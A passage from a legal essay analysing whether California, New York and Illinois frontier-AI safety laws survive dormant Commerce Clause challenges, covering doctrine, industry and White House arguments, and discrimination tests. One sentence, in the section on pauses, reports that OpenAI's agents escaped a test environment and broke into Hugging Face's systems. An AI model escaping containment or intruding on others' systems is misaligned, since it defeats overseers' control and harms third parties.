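*Southern Pacific* is the closest match to the complaint about AI. Arizona fined railroads that ran trains of more than 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars, when freight trains elsewhere often had more than 125. Railroads had to break up long trains on the way into the state and put them back together on the way out. Congress had considered regulating train length and declined, but the Supreme Court still struck down Arizona's limit, holding that if train length was to be regulated, the country needed a single rule. Frazier concludes that Congress's silence doesn't entitle a state to act, and that if it did, the strictest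 state would control the whole network.

Under the dormant Commerce Clause, a challenger usually has to prove discrimination or an excessive burden under *Pike*. Frazier's doctrine would have judges first ask whether the state has obstructed something a working union requires, such as an open market or a uniform rule. A law could then fail even if it treated all companies alike and cost them little, so the doctrine could reach statutes as even-handed and modest as SB 53.

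He offered the doctrine after *Ross* because that decision had weakened the usual way of challenging state laws, and he thought it unclear whether such a challenge could still defeat a neutral law. He also anticipated the objection that *Buck* is itself a dormant Commerce Clause case and so is open to the same doubts. He replies that the justices in *Ross* questioned balancing but not the principles of market access and national uniformity. He adds that other parts of the Constitution support his doctrine, though he admits that lawyers can't yet rely on them.

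The reply is only partly convincing, because judges weighed burdens against benefits in several of the cases he relies on. In *Southern Pacific*, the Court examined Arizona's safety evidence and found the benefit slight. In *Kassel*, only four justices joined the lead opinion, which called the safety interest behind Iowa's limit on truck length "illusory" but also said that states may impose some burdens in the name of safety where Congress has set no uniform standard. In *Buck*, Brandeis objected to a law whose main purpose was to prevent competition. If a court followed these cases closely, California could defend SB 53 by showing that the law has a genuine safety purpose and doesn't limit who may compete.

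Most of these decisions also concern roads and railways. Frazier thinks transport represented national commercial networks in general, which would include today's digital ones. A judge could accept that extension, but the cases don't require it. Frazier also has to treat *Bradley v. Public Utilities Commission of Ohio* (1933), in which the Court let Ohio keep an interstate trucker off a congested road, as a mistake.

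No court has adopted the obstruction doctrine. In a commentary for the Cato Institute, Frazier wrote that "no single source endorses this as a formal doctrine" and described his paper as the start of a research project. He doesn't think "a handful of cases under a pithy title" should reshape the law yet.

The doctrine would also leave a gap if courts did adopt it, because they could strike down a state law but not write a federal one. Frazier accepts that the result might be no rule at all, and says the Constitution tolerates this.

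### Investors, trade groups and the White House

In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy rely on existing dormant Commerce Clause law. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and would gain if those companies faced fewer rules. They concede that few state AI proposals openly discriminate against out-of-state businesses, and focus instead on burdens on interstate commerce and on states regulating conduct in other states.

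Their most useful contribution is a reply to the objection that transparency laws don't change the model. They argue that a company can't publish a safety document about only one state, because the risks and the testing are the same everywhere. New York could therefore make a firm in Seattle or Austin publish information about work its staff did entirely outside New York. This is true, and it shows that a duty to publish affects other states as surely as a rule on training does. But Ohio residents would receive only a document they can read or ignore, and their access to the model would not change.

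Perault and Ramaswamy worry most about start-ups and about open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and so can't keep them out of a particular state. Much of their case concerned the RAISE Act before New York amended it. They feared, for example, that New York could block a developer in Washington State from releasing an open-source model. The amended act has no such ban, and its revenue threshold for the heaviest duties excludes nearly all start-ups.

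Thierer (2025) of R Street makes a more political argument. Testifying at the same hearing as Frazier, he urged Congress to preempt state rules on frontier models without waiting for the courts, because those rules have "extraterritorial spillover effects". His second reason was that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence of their federal counterparts. This reason is more specific to AI than the first, because many industries are national but few raise questions about biological weapons. It is a stronger objection to a state that approves or blocks models than to one that collects incident reports.

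Thierer also acknowledged that Congress might leave some regulation of development to the states. He and Frazier later wrote that the enacted California and New York laws were more moderate than earlier versions, and that Congress could easily make their standards federal. So their objection to these two laws is mainly that state legislatures wrote them rather than Congress.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a trade group that lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. At least three of those companies probably have to comply with the state laws. Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, warned in the group's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that a firm might have to certify one model for California and another for New York. He also argued that fear of being sued in one important state could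 discourage companies from offering a tool anywhere.

When Wagener calls state rules "discriminatory", he means that they single out AI for restrictions that other technologies don't face, not that they are discriminatory in the legal sense. CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) makes this clear.

CCIA's complaint about fifty conflicting rules is hard to reconcile with the complaint that California governs the whole country. If every company follows California's standard nationwide, the country has one standard, even if the wrong people chose it. Both complaints can hold only when states add different requirements and companies have to meet the strictest version of each. This has happened to a small extent with incident deadlines and audits. Other differences between California and New York have narrowed. CCIA's *An Examination of California and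 New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) contrasted California's maximum penalty of $1 million with New York's proposed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York has since cut those figures to $1 million and $3 million.

The Trump administration adopted the division between development and use in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress dated March 20. It wrote that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", because development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". States would keep their general laws against fraud and those protecting children and consumers, as well as control of zoning for data centres and of their own use of AI. They could not penalise developers when somebody else used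 a model to break the law.

The administration has an obvious interest in this division because it would move decisions from governors to Washington. The governors of California, New York and Illinois are all political opponents of the president. R Street, in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, called the plan a sensible basis for AI governance.

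The White House gave only that sentence of reasoning for its rule on development. That AI development is interstate can't justify the rule by itself, because pork, cars and most of what Americans buy are interstate too. Elsewhere in the document, the White House asked Congress to preempt only state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". A critique in Just Security noted that this phrase comes from dormant Commerce Clause cases and has no settled meaning in preemption law. The ban on regulating development is broader and, on its face, would cover even a publication rule that imposed little burden.

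The White House also proposed little federal regulation to replace the state rules that would be lost. It asked Congress to ensure that national security agencies understand frontier models and plan for their dangers, in consultation with developers, and it opposed creating a new federal body to write rules for AI. Under these recommendations, people in Ohio would no longer be subject to rules made in Sacramento, but they would not gain a federal safety standard written by their own representatives.

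## The case that these effects are ordinary and lawful

Defenders of the state laws mostly accept that California's rules affect people in Ohio. They argue that any large state's laws affect people in other states, and that Congress, where Ohio has a vote, can override state laws it opposes.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. That month, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025) that the best-known state laws on frontier AI would probably survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause.

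### Equal treatment and safety

Bullock reads *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* to mean that a state law is generally valid unless it deliberately favours local businesses, and he notes that even critics of the AI laws usually admit that those laws don't. Each of the three statutes puts the same duties on every developer above its thresholds, wherever the developer is based.

Critics therefore rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church*, the Arizona cantaloupe case. Bullock points out that Arizona's only aim in that case was to help its own growers. The Supreme Court noted that Arizona's order was not a safety law, and that it had long considered safety a suitable subject for local regulation. SB 53 aims to prevent mass deaths, so on Bullock's reading it starts from a much stronger legal position than the cantaloupe order.

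Perault and Ramaswamy had argued that the RAISE Act was unlikely to make people much safer. Bullock answers that New York's legislature considered that question and disagreed. He quotes Gorsuch's opinion in *Ross*, that such choices "usually belong to the people and their elected representatives", and doubts that a federal court would overrule the legislature.

Both points are weaker than they look. Arizona's limit on train length and Iowa's limit on truck length were safety laws too, and the Supreme Court struck down both. The words Bullock quotes come from a part of Gorsuch's opinion that only Justices Thomas and Barrett joined, and the other six justices kept the *Pike* test. Gorsuch's concern was that judges could not compare the price of pork with moral objections to cruelty, whereas a judge can compare a delay or a compliance bill with a gain in safety, at least roughly.

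Bullock's prediction depends heavily on how little the laws demand. He describes SB 53 as "light-touch" and says it requires the kind of safety protocols that every frontier developer already publishes. With a burden that small, California doesn't need to prove a large benefit.

Some critics of state regulation also expect little help from judges. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) complained that *Ross* had weakened "a key constitutional check on state overreach". In *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, Bullock (2025) called the Commerce Clause argument "legally meritless" in November. A month later, after more research, he was slightly more cautious and called it "legally dubious".

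He also conceded that some state AI laws would fail. A law that burdened out-of-state developers but exempted local ones to give them an advantage would probably be unconstitutional. He hadn't read every state bill, and he thought the Justice Department might well defeat one or more of them.

One of Bullock's supporting points, that no company had sued over the most notable state AI laws, is now weaker. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, made the same point in Delaware Public Media's *President Trump moves to block state AI laws* (2025). At that time SB 53 had not taken effect and New York's governor had not signed the RAISE Act, so companies had little reason to sue over either. Since then, xAI and the Justice Department have sued over a Colorado AI law, which the state rewrote before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President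 or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, responds to the complaint about a patchwork of fifty different laws. It argues that differences between state laws are a normal feature of federalism rather than a constitutional injury, and that the dormant Commerce Clause allows them unless a company truly cannot comply or a state is protecting its own businesses. This is correct as a matter of law. Fifty AI laws could be bad policy even if each one is valid, though opponents of state regulation often treat the two questions as one.

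However, the essay defends SB 53 less completely than it defends other AI laws. Its examples concern consumer protection, discrimination and children's safety, and it argues partly that companies can adapt a product to each state, which doesn't help with a training run. The essay also argues in the states' favour that they don't impose design choices on the whole country. That is true of the three frontier laws, but it would not be true if a state dictated training data.

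### Congress's decision not to intervene

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with both of Ohio's senators in the majority. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed (Olivier Sylvain, *Why Trump's AI EO Will be DOA in Court*, 2025). Members of Congress who opposed the second attempt called the Senate vote "a clear, bipartisan message" in a letter from Matsui's office (2025).

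Defenders of the states say this is how federalism is supposed to work. The Harvard Law Review essay describes a sequence in which states regulate a new technology first, courts review particular laws, and Congress sets a national rule if it wants one. Consumer protection, environmental regulation and financial oversight all developed this way. In Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026), Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called it "absurd" for Congress to do nothing and also forbid the states to act.

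Congressional inaction proves little legally. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that Congress's silence gives the states no authority to fill the gap. The Supreme Court has required Congress to be "unmistakably clear" before a state may do what the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid, and removing a moratorium from a bill falls far short of that standard. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* noted the irony that a court could use the Commerce Clause to strike down the laws that senators had chosen to leave alone. But Perault and Ramaswamy's reply doesn't make the laws invalid, because states have a general power to protect their residents and don't need permission from Congress to use it.

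The argument is stronger against the complaint that people in Ohio had no say, because their senators had a direct chance to stop California and voted not to. But the moratorium was so broad that, as Wiener pointed out, it would have displaced laws against deepfake pornography, so a vote against it was not a vote for SB 53. Overriding the law is also much harder than passing it was. California needed one legislature and one governor, while Ohioans need both houses of Congress and usually the president.

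### What state officials have said

The sponsors of these laws aren't embarrassed by their national effect. In 2024, while promoting the stricter SB 1047, Wiener said in KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills* that he would "love to have one unified, federal law". By 2026 he described SB 53 as a "good national standard", though not a final one.

Bores accepted more of the critics' case, agreeing in principle that fifty different state standards with no federal one "could hamstring development". But he said this wasn't the situation in December 2025, when only California had enacted such a standard. There are now three state laws, but they are so alike that his point mostly holds. His solution was a federal law, which he was then running for Congress to help write.

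Earlier, he and State Senator Andrew Gounardes had called blocking state action a gamble with "democratic accountability" (Gounardes and Bores, *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*). But New York's legislators are accountable only to New Yorkers, so this doesn't address Frazier's complaint about people in other states.

Support from officials elsewhere is more useful evidence:

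- **Attorneys general, November 2025.** The National Association of Attorneys General, or NAAG (2025), published a letter from 36 of them opposing a federal ban on state AI laws. The signatories included Ohio, Indiana, Tennessee and Mississippi.
- **Republican legislators, March 2026.** More than 50, from 22 states, asked Trump to ease the pressure on states that were considering AI bills, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026).
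- **Legislators of both parties, June 2026.** A group of 203, from 42 states, opposed a three-year federal freeze on state laws about AI development. A Massachusetts Democrat, Michael Moore, and an Ohio Republican, Louis Blessing, led the effort (*203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from Michael Moore's office).
- **Attorneys general, September 2026.** A group of 26 asked Congress for federal oversight of safety testing, and asked it not to preempt state laws (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026)). Ohio's did not sign this one.

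The June letter is the most relevant because it concerned the regulation of AI development. The 36 attorneys general wrote mainly about scams, deepfakes and harm to vulnerable people, which a state can police without affecting other states. All these officials also had a reason to defend their own powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further and claimed a benefit for people in other states, telling Congress that preemption would "deny all Americans the benefits of state-led experimentation".

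Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, tried to pass a frontier AI bill, HB 286, that used the same thresholds as California's law. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days, and write child protection plans for popular chatbots, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The leading developers all have their head offices outside Utah, so the bill would have regulated companies based in other states.

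The bill passed a House committee without dissent but died after the White House told Utah's Senate leaders that it was "categorically opposed". Its Senate sponsor said the administration had raised national security concerns but did not explain them when KUER (2026) asked. State Senator Daniel McCay objected on the basis of Utah's own interests, telling AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) that the bill "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business". Fiefia challenged McCay in the June primary and won with 69.5 percent of the vote.

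Fiefia told AP that standing up for states' rights matters most when a president of one's own party is in power. But *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that, at a panel in Washington on December 1, 2026, he said states should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government dealt with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Catastrophic risk is the main subject of SB 53, and his view of who should eventually regulate it is close to Frazier's. They disagree about what states should do in the meantime, since Fiefia plans to bring his bill back next year.

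Bullock also relies on his claim that New York voters overwhelmingly support the RAISE Act. That support is a good reason for a judge to leave the decision to New York's legislature, but even a large majority in New York doesn't justify the law to someone in Ohio.

A University of Maryland survey covered 20,000 voters in 28 competitive congressional districts. In Colorado's 8th district, 80 percent of Democrats and 84 percent of Republicans thought new AI programs should have to pass a government-designed test before release, according to Colorado Politics' *Survey* (2026). That requirement is much stricter than anything in California's SB 53, so the law probably isn't forcing unwanted caution on the rest of the country. But the same voters favoured a new federal agency to write and enforce the rules, so the survey is not evidence that they would welcome a test designed by California.

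### States as test sites

Bonta, Fiefia and Sylvain all describe states as laboratories, a metaphor that comes from a 1932 dissent by Justice Louis Brandeis. He wrote that a state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". The policy in that case was an Oklahoma law requiring a licence to make and sell ice. An ice plant serves its own town, but critics of SB 53 would say that a state can't regulate frontier models without risk to the rest of the country.

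The metaphor is also flawed because an experiment needs a comparison group. If developers follow California's rules everywhere, no group of Americans uses models built without them, so researchers can't compare Ohio with California to find out whether SB 53 made anyone safer. Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too early to judge the law's success, and the lack of a comparison group would make it harder to judge later, too.

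States can still test how a rule works in practice. Laura Caroli's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared six state bills with European rules and voluntary company commitments. The strictest proposals failed, including SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, while more modest ones became law. This is mostly evidence about which rules legislatures will pass, rather than which rules prevent accidents.

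Audits are a better example. Drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but the final versions did not. The law firm Akerman observed that neither state had a clear way to check whether a developer was following its own framework. Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028, will show whether qualified auditors exist and whether their reports are useful. Congress could learn from either result. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, already borrows the states' threshold of 10^26 operations.

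### Licences, release bans and pauses

If a state went much further and required every developer to get a licence, treating them all equally would still protect it from a claim of discrimination, and its safety purpose would still count. But the weighing of burdens and benefits would change completely, because people in other states could lose access to a model or wait months for it. Four justices in *Ross* were willing to count harm to the national market beyond the producers' own costs.

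A licence to offer a model in New York would be the easiest of these measures to defend. A company that disliked the terms could stay out, and New Yorkers would bear most of the loss, much as Californians do under Proposition 12. Frazier would probably still object, because he separates laws that burden commerce from laws that obstruct it, and a licence controls access to a market. But the bus certificate in *Buck v. Kuykendall*, the main case he relies on, was meant to limit competition. A licence that depended on passing safety tests would be easier to defend.

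The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, contained a release ban. The ban was still in the act when Bullock predicted that the act would survive, but he did not discuss it separately. Bores defended the ban by comparing AI developers to tobacco companies, which knew that cigarettes caused cancer and kept selling them. The ban would have applied only when a developer's own tests showed an extreme danger, so whenever it deprived other states of a model, the benefit would also have been very large. That is a respectable defence, both in court and outside it, but it depends on the developer's judgement being right.

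A pause on training is the hardest state rule to defend. A company couldn't pause training for one state's customers alone, so a legislature chosen by about 12 percent of Americans would decide when everyone got the next model. A court would probably want strong evidence of danger before accepting such a large burden. Congress could override the state, but perhaps not quickly enough. Fiefia's complaint about the proposed federal freeze, that "three years is a lifetime in AI", applies to a state pause too, since even a few months would matter.

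The sponsors themselves have not proposed a state-ordered pause. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the Illinois act, called on developers to slow down until safety research caught up. They wanted the companies to negotiate the pace among themselves and have independent third parties verify it, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), from Scott Wiener's office. They added that a pact would not replace state or federal action, so they weren't conceding that states lack the power to order a pause. But a pact could cover every leading developer wherever it trained its models, which an order from one state might not.

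## Whether the laws favour in-state firms over outsiders

A court hearing a discrimination claim would ask whether California gives its own businesses an advantage over competitors from elsewhere. In *West Lynn Creamery Inc. v. Healy* (1994), the Supreme Court defined protectionism as measures "designed to benefit in-state economic interests by burdening out-of-state competitors". People in Ohio can reasonably complain that California's legislators don't answer to them, but that isn't discrimination in this sense. Whether a law discriminates matters because courts almost always strike down discriminatory laws but usually uphold neutral ones under the *Pike* test.

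None of the three frontier AI laws discriminates in this sense, apart from one small oddity in New York's treatment of universities.

### How courts find discrimination

A challenger can rely on a law's wording, its practical effect or its purpose.

Discrimination is easiest to prove when it is in the wording of the law. In *Philadelphia v. New Jersey* (1978), New Jersey had banned most waste from other states while leaving its landfills open to its own. The state said it was saving scarce land from pollution, and the challengers said it was keeping disposal cheap for its residents. The Supreme Court did not decide which was right. New Jersey could pursue either aim by slowing the flow of all waste into its landfills, but it could not discriminate against goods from other states "unless there is some reason, apart from their origin, to treat them differently". The Court distinguished quarantine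 laws on this ground, because they keep out harmful goods wherever they come from.

A law can also discriminate without mentioning other states. In *Hunt v. Washington Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), North Carolina required all closed containers of apples, wherever the apples were grown, to carry the federal grade or no grade. Washington State produced about 30 percent of the country's apples, and its growers had built a reputation on their own stricter grades, which they printed on their boxes. To sell in North Carolina, they would have had to cover up the labels, repack the apples or give up printed boxes altogether, while North Carolina's growers carried on as before. The Court found that the rule raised outsiders' costs, took away an advantage they had earned and put their best apples on a level with local ones. It ruled against North Carolina, which could instead have asked growers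 to print the federal grade alongside their own.

Proof of a protectionist purpose can also be enough, according to a footnote in *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery Co.* (1981), but that case shows how reluctant the Court is to infer one. Minnesota had banned the sale of milk in throwaway plastic containers but allowed cardboard cartons. Companies in other states made all the plastic resin, while the pulpwood for cartons was a major Minnesota product. The trial judge found that the legislature's actual purpose was to help local dairy and pulpwood businesses. The Supreme Court still upheld the ban, accepting that its main aims were to save resources and reduce waste. It didn't think the law was invalid merely because some legislators had promoted it as good for local industry.

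Justice Lewis Powell, who dissented on this point, would have sent the question of discrimination back to Minnesota's highest court. He noted that judges may disregard a legislature's stated purpose if they consider it a pretext, so California can't win a discrimination case just by calling SB 53 a safety law.

### The wording of the three laws

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all select developers by revenue and by the computing power used to train a model, neither of which depends on where a company is based. The Illinois General Assembly defined a frontier developer as any "person" who trains such a model, a term that covers both individuals and multinationals, and did not mention a home state. The New York and Illinois laws refer to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, but the same condition applies to local and outside firms.

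The Illinois act requires annual audits and sets rules for the auditor's expertise and independence but not its location, so a developer in San Francisco can hire a firm in Boston. Requiring an Illinois auditor would have favoured local firms and resembled the order in *Pike* that a grower pack its cantaloupes in Arizona.

One provision of New York's law does depend on location, as the exemption for academic research covers only colleges and universities in New York. Read literally, the exemption would not cover a Massachusetts university that did the same research on a model operating partly in New York. A judge might well object, but the restriction has almost no practical importance because a frontier training run costs far more than a university can normally spend. If a court struck down the exemption, it would probably leave OpenAI's and Google's duties unchanged.

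### Which companies bear the burden

No state has published a list of the developers its law covers. The table below lists the seven companies most likely to be covered, sorted by head office location.

| Law | In-state developers | Outside developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 4 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta) | 3 (SpaceX, which owns xAI; Microsoft; Amazon) |
| New York RAISE Act | 0 | 7 |
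| Illinois SB 315 | 0 | 7 |

Microsoft and Amazon may not have trained a model above the threshold. Without them, California's law covers four in-state developers and one outsider, while the laws in the other two states cover five outsiders and no in-state developers. xAI did its main research in Palo Alto before SpaceX bought it, so California's share of the burden is arguably larger than the table shows. Any foreign developers would add to the outside column for every law.

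Descriptions of the Illinois law also tend to use Californian companies as examples. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) cited OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law* named their products, ChatGPT and Claude.

California's position is easier to defend. In *Clover Leaf*, the Court noted that several of the companies suing Minnesota were Minnesota firms, including two of the three dairies. It called the presence of major local interests harmed by the law "a powerful safeguard against legislative abuse". A legislature is unlikely to pass an unreasonable law to hurt outsiders if its own large employers would also suffer, because those employers can lobby it and their workers vote.

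This safeguard has already worked in California, where Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 after heavy lobbying. It also protects outsiders to some extent. Amazon is based outside California but shares Google's interest in keeping compliance costs low, and a customer in Ohio who wants a new model quickly shares OpenAI's interest in selling it.

Harm to in-state businesses is only evidence that a law is fair, though, and doesn't make a discriminatory law valid. In *Philadelphia*, New Jersey defended its waste ban by pointing out that some of the landfill operators challenging it were New Jersey businesses. The state still lost, because the ban was discriminatory on its face.

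### Laws that fall only on outsiders

New York and Illinois have no local developer to share the burden of their laws, which fall almost entirely on companies based elsewhere. This looks much more like discrimination. The Supreme Court considered this kind of situation in *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978).

Maryland found that refiners had supplied their own petrol stations better than independent ones during the 1973 oil shortage, so it barred producers and refiners from running stations in the state. Nobody produced or refined oil in Maryland, so every company that had to give up its stations was from outside. Exxon alone had 36. Three other refiners sold in Maryland only through their own stations, and evidence at trial suggested that they might leave.

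The Court upheld the law. Maryland had no local refiners, so the claim that the law favoured them over outside refiners had no basis. The oil companies also argued that the law protected Maryland's independent petrol stations, which competed with theirs. The Court answered that out-of-state retailers such as Sears, Roebuck could run stations in Maryland on the same terms as local ones, provided they didn't refine oil. A burden that falls only on outside companies therefore doesn't by itself prove discrimination. The Court also said that the Commerce Clause "protects the interstate market, not particular interstate firms".

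New York's position is very close to Maryland's. New York has no frontier developer, so the RAISE Act can't be protecting one from OpenAI. A challenger could make an argument like Exxon's, that New York is helping local start-ups that sell smaller models in competition with the big developers. But a start-up in Austin or Boston can sell a smaller model in New York on the same terms. The Illinois law can be defended on the same grounds.

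*Exxon* has the uncomfortable consequence that, as far as discrimination is concerned, a state without an industry can regulate it more freely than a state with one. New York's legislators did not lose the support of any large local developer by passing the RAISE Act, so out-of-state developers had less political protection there than in California. That is a fair reason to look harder at the burdens the New York and Illinois laws place on other states, but it doesn't show that either law favours anyone.

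The similarity between the laws also counts against a protectionist explanation. A state that wanted to protect local firms would have little reason to copy rules that firms elsewhere already had to follow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described the three AI laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a national compliance standard in practice. North Carolina's apple rule, by contrast, was unique among the 50 states, which is why it burdened growers who sold nationwide.

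### Arguments for hidden favouritism

A more suspicious reader could still argue that the laws help local companies indirectly.

The revenue threshold exempts nearly every start-up from the heaviest duties. California has far more AI start-ups than any other state, so its threshold could favour local businesses. This is the most plausible argument that the laws favour in-state firms, because a company can raise a great deal of money and train a very large model before it earns much. Amazon, in Seattle, could then face duties that a well-funded San Francisco rival avoids.

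Google and Meta, which are based in California, would also face the requirements for large developers, while a start-up in Seattle would be exempt. According to a footnote in *Exxon*, a regulation may have a discriminatory effect if it increases local goods' share of a market at the expense of goods from outside. A revenue threshold might shift sales from large companies to small ones, but there is little reason to expect it to shift them from Washington State to California. Smaller frontier developers are also not fully exempt, because they must still publish a report on each new model.

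New York's threshold is even harder to explain as favouritism towards its own start-ups. The original RAISE Act covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), but the final version adopted California's definition instead. That change helped companies that spend heavily on a model before they earn much, and most investment in such companies goes to California.

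A threshold could still discriminate if a legislature set it to exempt a particular in-state company. Suppose a New York firm earning $600 million a year began training frontier models, and the legislature then raised the threshold to $700 million while every other serious competitor earned billions. The wording would remain neutral, but a court would have good reason to treat the change as the Supreme Court treated North Carolina's apple rule.

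SB 53 also provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud platform for AI research. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the platform was meant to expand "safe and equitable" research. Even the design work depends on state funding, according to a second California Legislature analysis. If California eventually offers cheap computing to local researchers and companies, competitors in Texas might consider that unfair.

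States have much more freedom to spend money than to regulate. The Court in *Philadelphia* expressly left open whether a state may spend its funds solely on its own residents and businesses, and subsidies to local industry are common. But in *West Lynn* the Court struck down a Massachusetts scheme that charged dealers on all the milk they sold in the state, most of which came from other states, and gave the money to Massachusetts dairy farmers. The payments offset the charge on local milk, so in practice only outside milk bore it.

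California would have a similar problem if it charged every developer a fee on sales in the state and used the money to give Californian developers free computing. SB 53 charges no such fee and provides only for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster, so CalCompute is no reason to strike down the law's safety duties. New York and Illinois do charge large developers, but the fees fund the offices that oversee those developers and don't subsidize local competitors.

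Another charge is that big companies welcome regulation because it burdens smaller rivals more. Perault and Ramaswamy, of Andreessen Horowitz, warn that such laws could protect large in-state companies against challengers from other states. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law, which found that profits fell by 12 percent at small companies and by less than 5 percent at large ones.

It is reasonable to worry that these laws favour established companies. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and a company that already publishes a safety framework gives up little when the state makes its rivals publish one. But a law that favours big companies over small ones discriminates against other states only if the big ones are local and the small ones are not. Anthropic's closest rivals, OpenAI and Google, are also in California, as are most of the start-ups that might challenge them. SB 53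 also puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies, which weakens the comparison with Europe's privacy law. New York and Illinois have no large local developer to protect.

*Hunt* suggests a better version of this argument. The main developers, most of them Californian, had already been publishing safety frameworks before SB 53, so a rival from elsewhere might say that California had turned its own companies' habits into law and left only outsiders to change. This complaint would be serious if outsiders had been doing something different, but Microsoft and Amazon had also published safety policies. The laws also let a careful developer keep its advantage, whereas the apple rule stopped Washington's growers from advertising their better grades. The Illinois General Assembly encouraged developers to disclose more than its act requires, and they may use the model documentation they already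 publish if it contains the required information.

There is not much evidence of a protectionist motive either. In *Hunt*, North Carolina's agriculture commissioner said he wanted to consult local apple producers before supporting an exemption, because they were "mainly responsible for this legislation being passed". The California Legislature's analysis lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the source of SB 53. All three are advocacy organisations that don't make AI models. Governor Kathy Hochul said New York's law was about "holding the biggest developers accountable", according to Davis Polk (2026). Those developers are all from outside New York, but she was describing their size.

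Governor Pritzker of Illinois came closer to economic boasting. JURIST reported the state's claim to be a national leader in setting guardrails for "responsible innovation and growth". Politicians make similar claims about most bills, and after *Clover Leaf* a court would need much more than that to find that the law favours in-state firms.

### Agreement between critics and defenders

Several opponents of the state laws don't rely on the argument that the laws discriminate against out-of-state firms. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote that the rule against such discrimination "is of limited significance here", although they had a strong incentive to use the argument if they thought it would work.

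The law firm Arnold & Porter reached a similar conclusion in *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for an industry group, the American Innovators Network. It said that states know about the rule and typically avoid laws that are protectionist on their face, so challengers are more likely to attack AI laws for their reach beyond the state or their burden on commerce. Both statements are mainly about the laws' wording and don't rule out a hidden preference, but neither document names a local company that any of the three laws helps.

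Thomas Farlow, a law student whose essay Vanderbilt Law School published, went further and wrote that none of the significant state AI laws treats in-state and out-of-state interests differently. But he also thinks a patchwork of these laws could bring AI development almost to a halt, and that a court would then find the burden excessive.

Jed Stiglitz, who directs the Center for Law and AI at Cornell University, told Axios (*Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court*) that the core of the apparent Commerce Clause argument in President Trump's December 2025 executive order "requires discrimination by one state against other states". He found it hard to see discrimination as the purpose of laws driven by concerns such as public safety. The government would probably lose against all three frontier laws if it argued discrimination, but it could instead rely on the *Pike* test or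 on the laws' reach into other states.

### A statute that would fail

Suppose California passed a Model Inspection Act. A developer with its principal office outside California would have to wait 90 days after filing its safety report before offering a new frontier model to Californians. A developer with its principal office in the state could release the model on the day it filed.

SpaceX, Microsoft and Amazon would then reach the country's largest state market three months after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, even if all seven finished their models on the same day. The act would discriminate on its face. It would also resemble a Florida law that barred bank holding companies with principal offices in other states from selling investment advice. The Court listed that law in *Clover Leaf* among those it had struck down.

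California might argue that its inspectors can visit a laboratory in Palo Alto more easily than one in Seattle. This argument would almost certainly fail under *Philadelphia*, even if the legislature cared only about safety, because California could instead require every developer to admit inspectors and pay for their travel. It also wouldn't help that 90 days is a short time, because a court weighs burdens against benefits only when a law is even-handed, and this law favours in-state firms.

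The legislature could try to disguise the preference by removing the reference to head offices and waiving the waiting period for any developer with at least 500 safety staff in California. Any company could qualify in theory, but OpenAI and Google might do so without moving anyone, while Amazon would have to transfer staff from Seattle. A judge would probably strike down this version too because, like the law in *Hunt*, it would raise outsiders' costs while local firms carried on as before.

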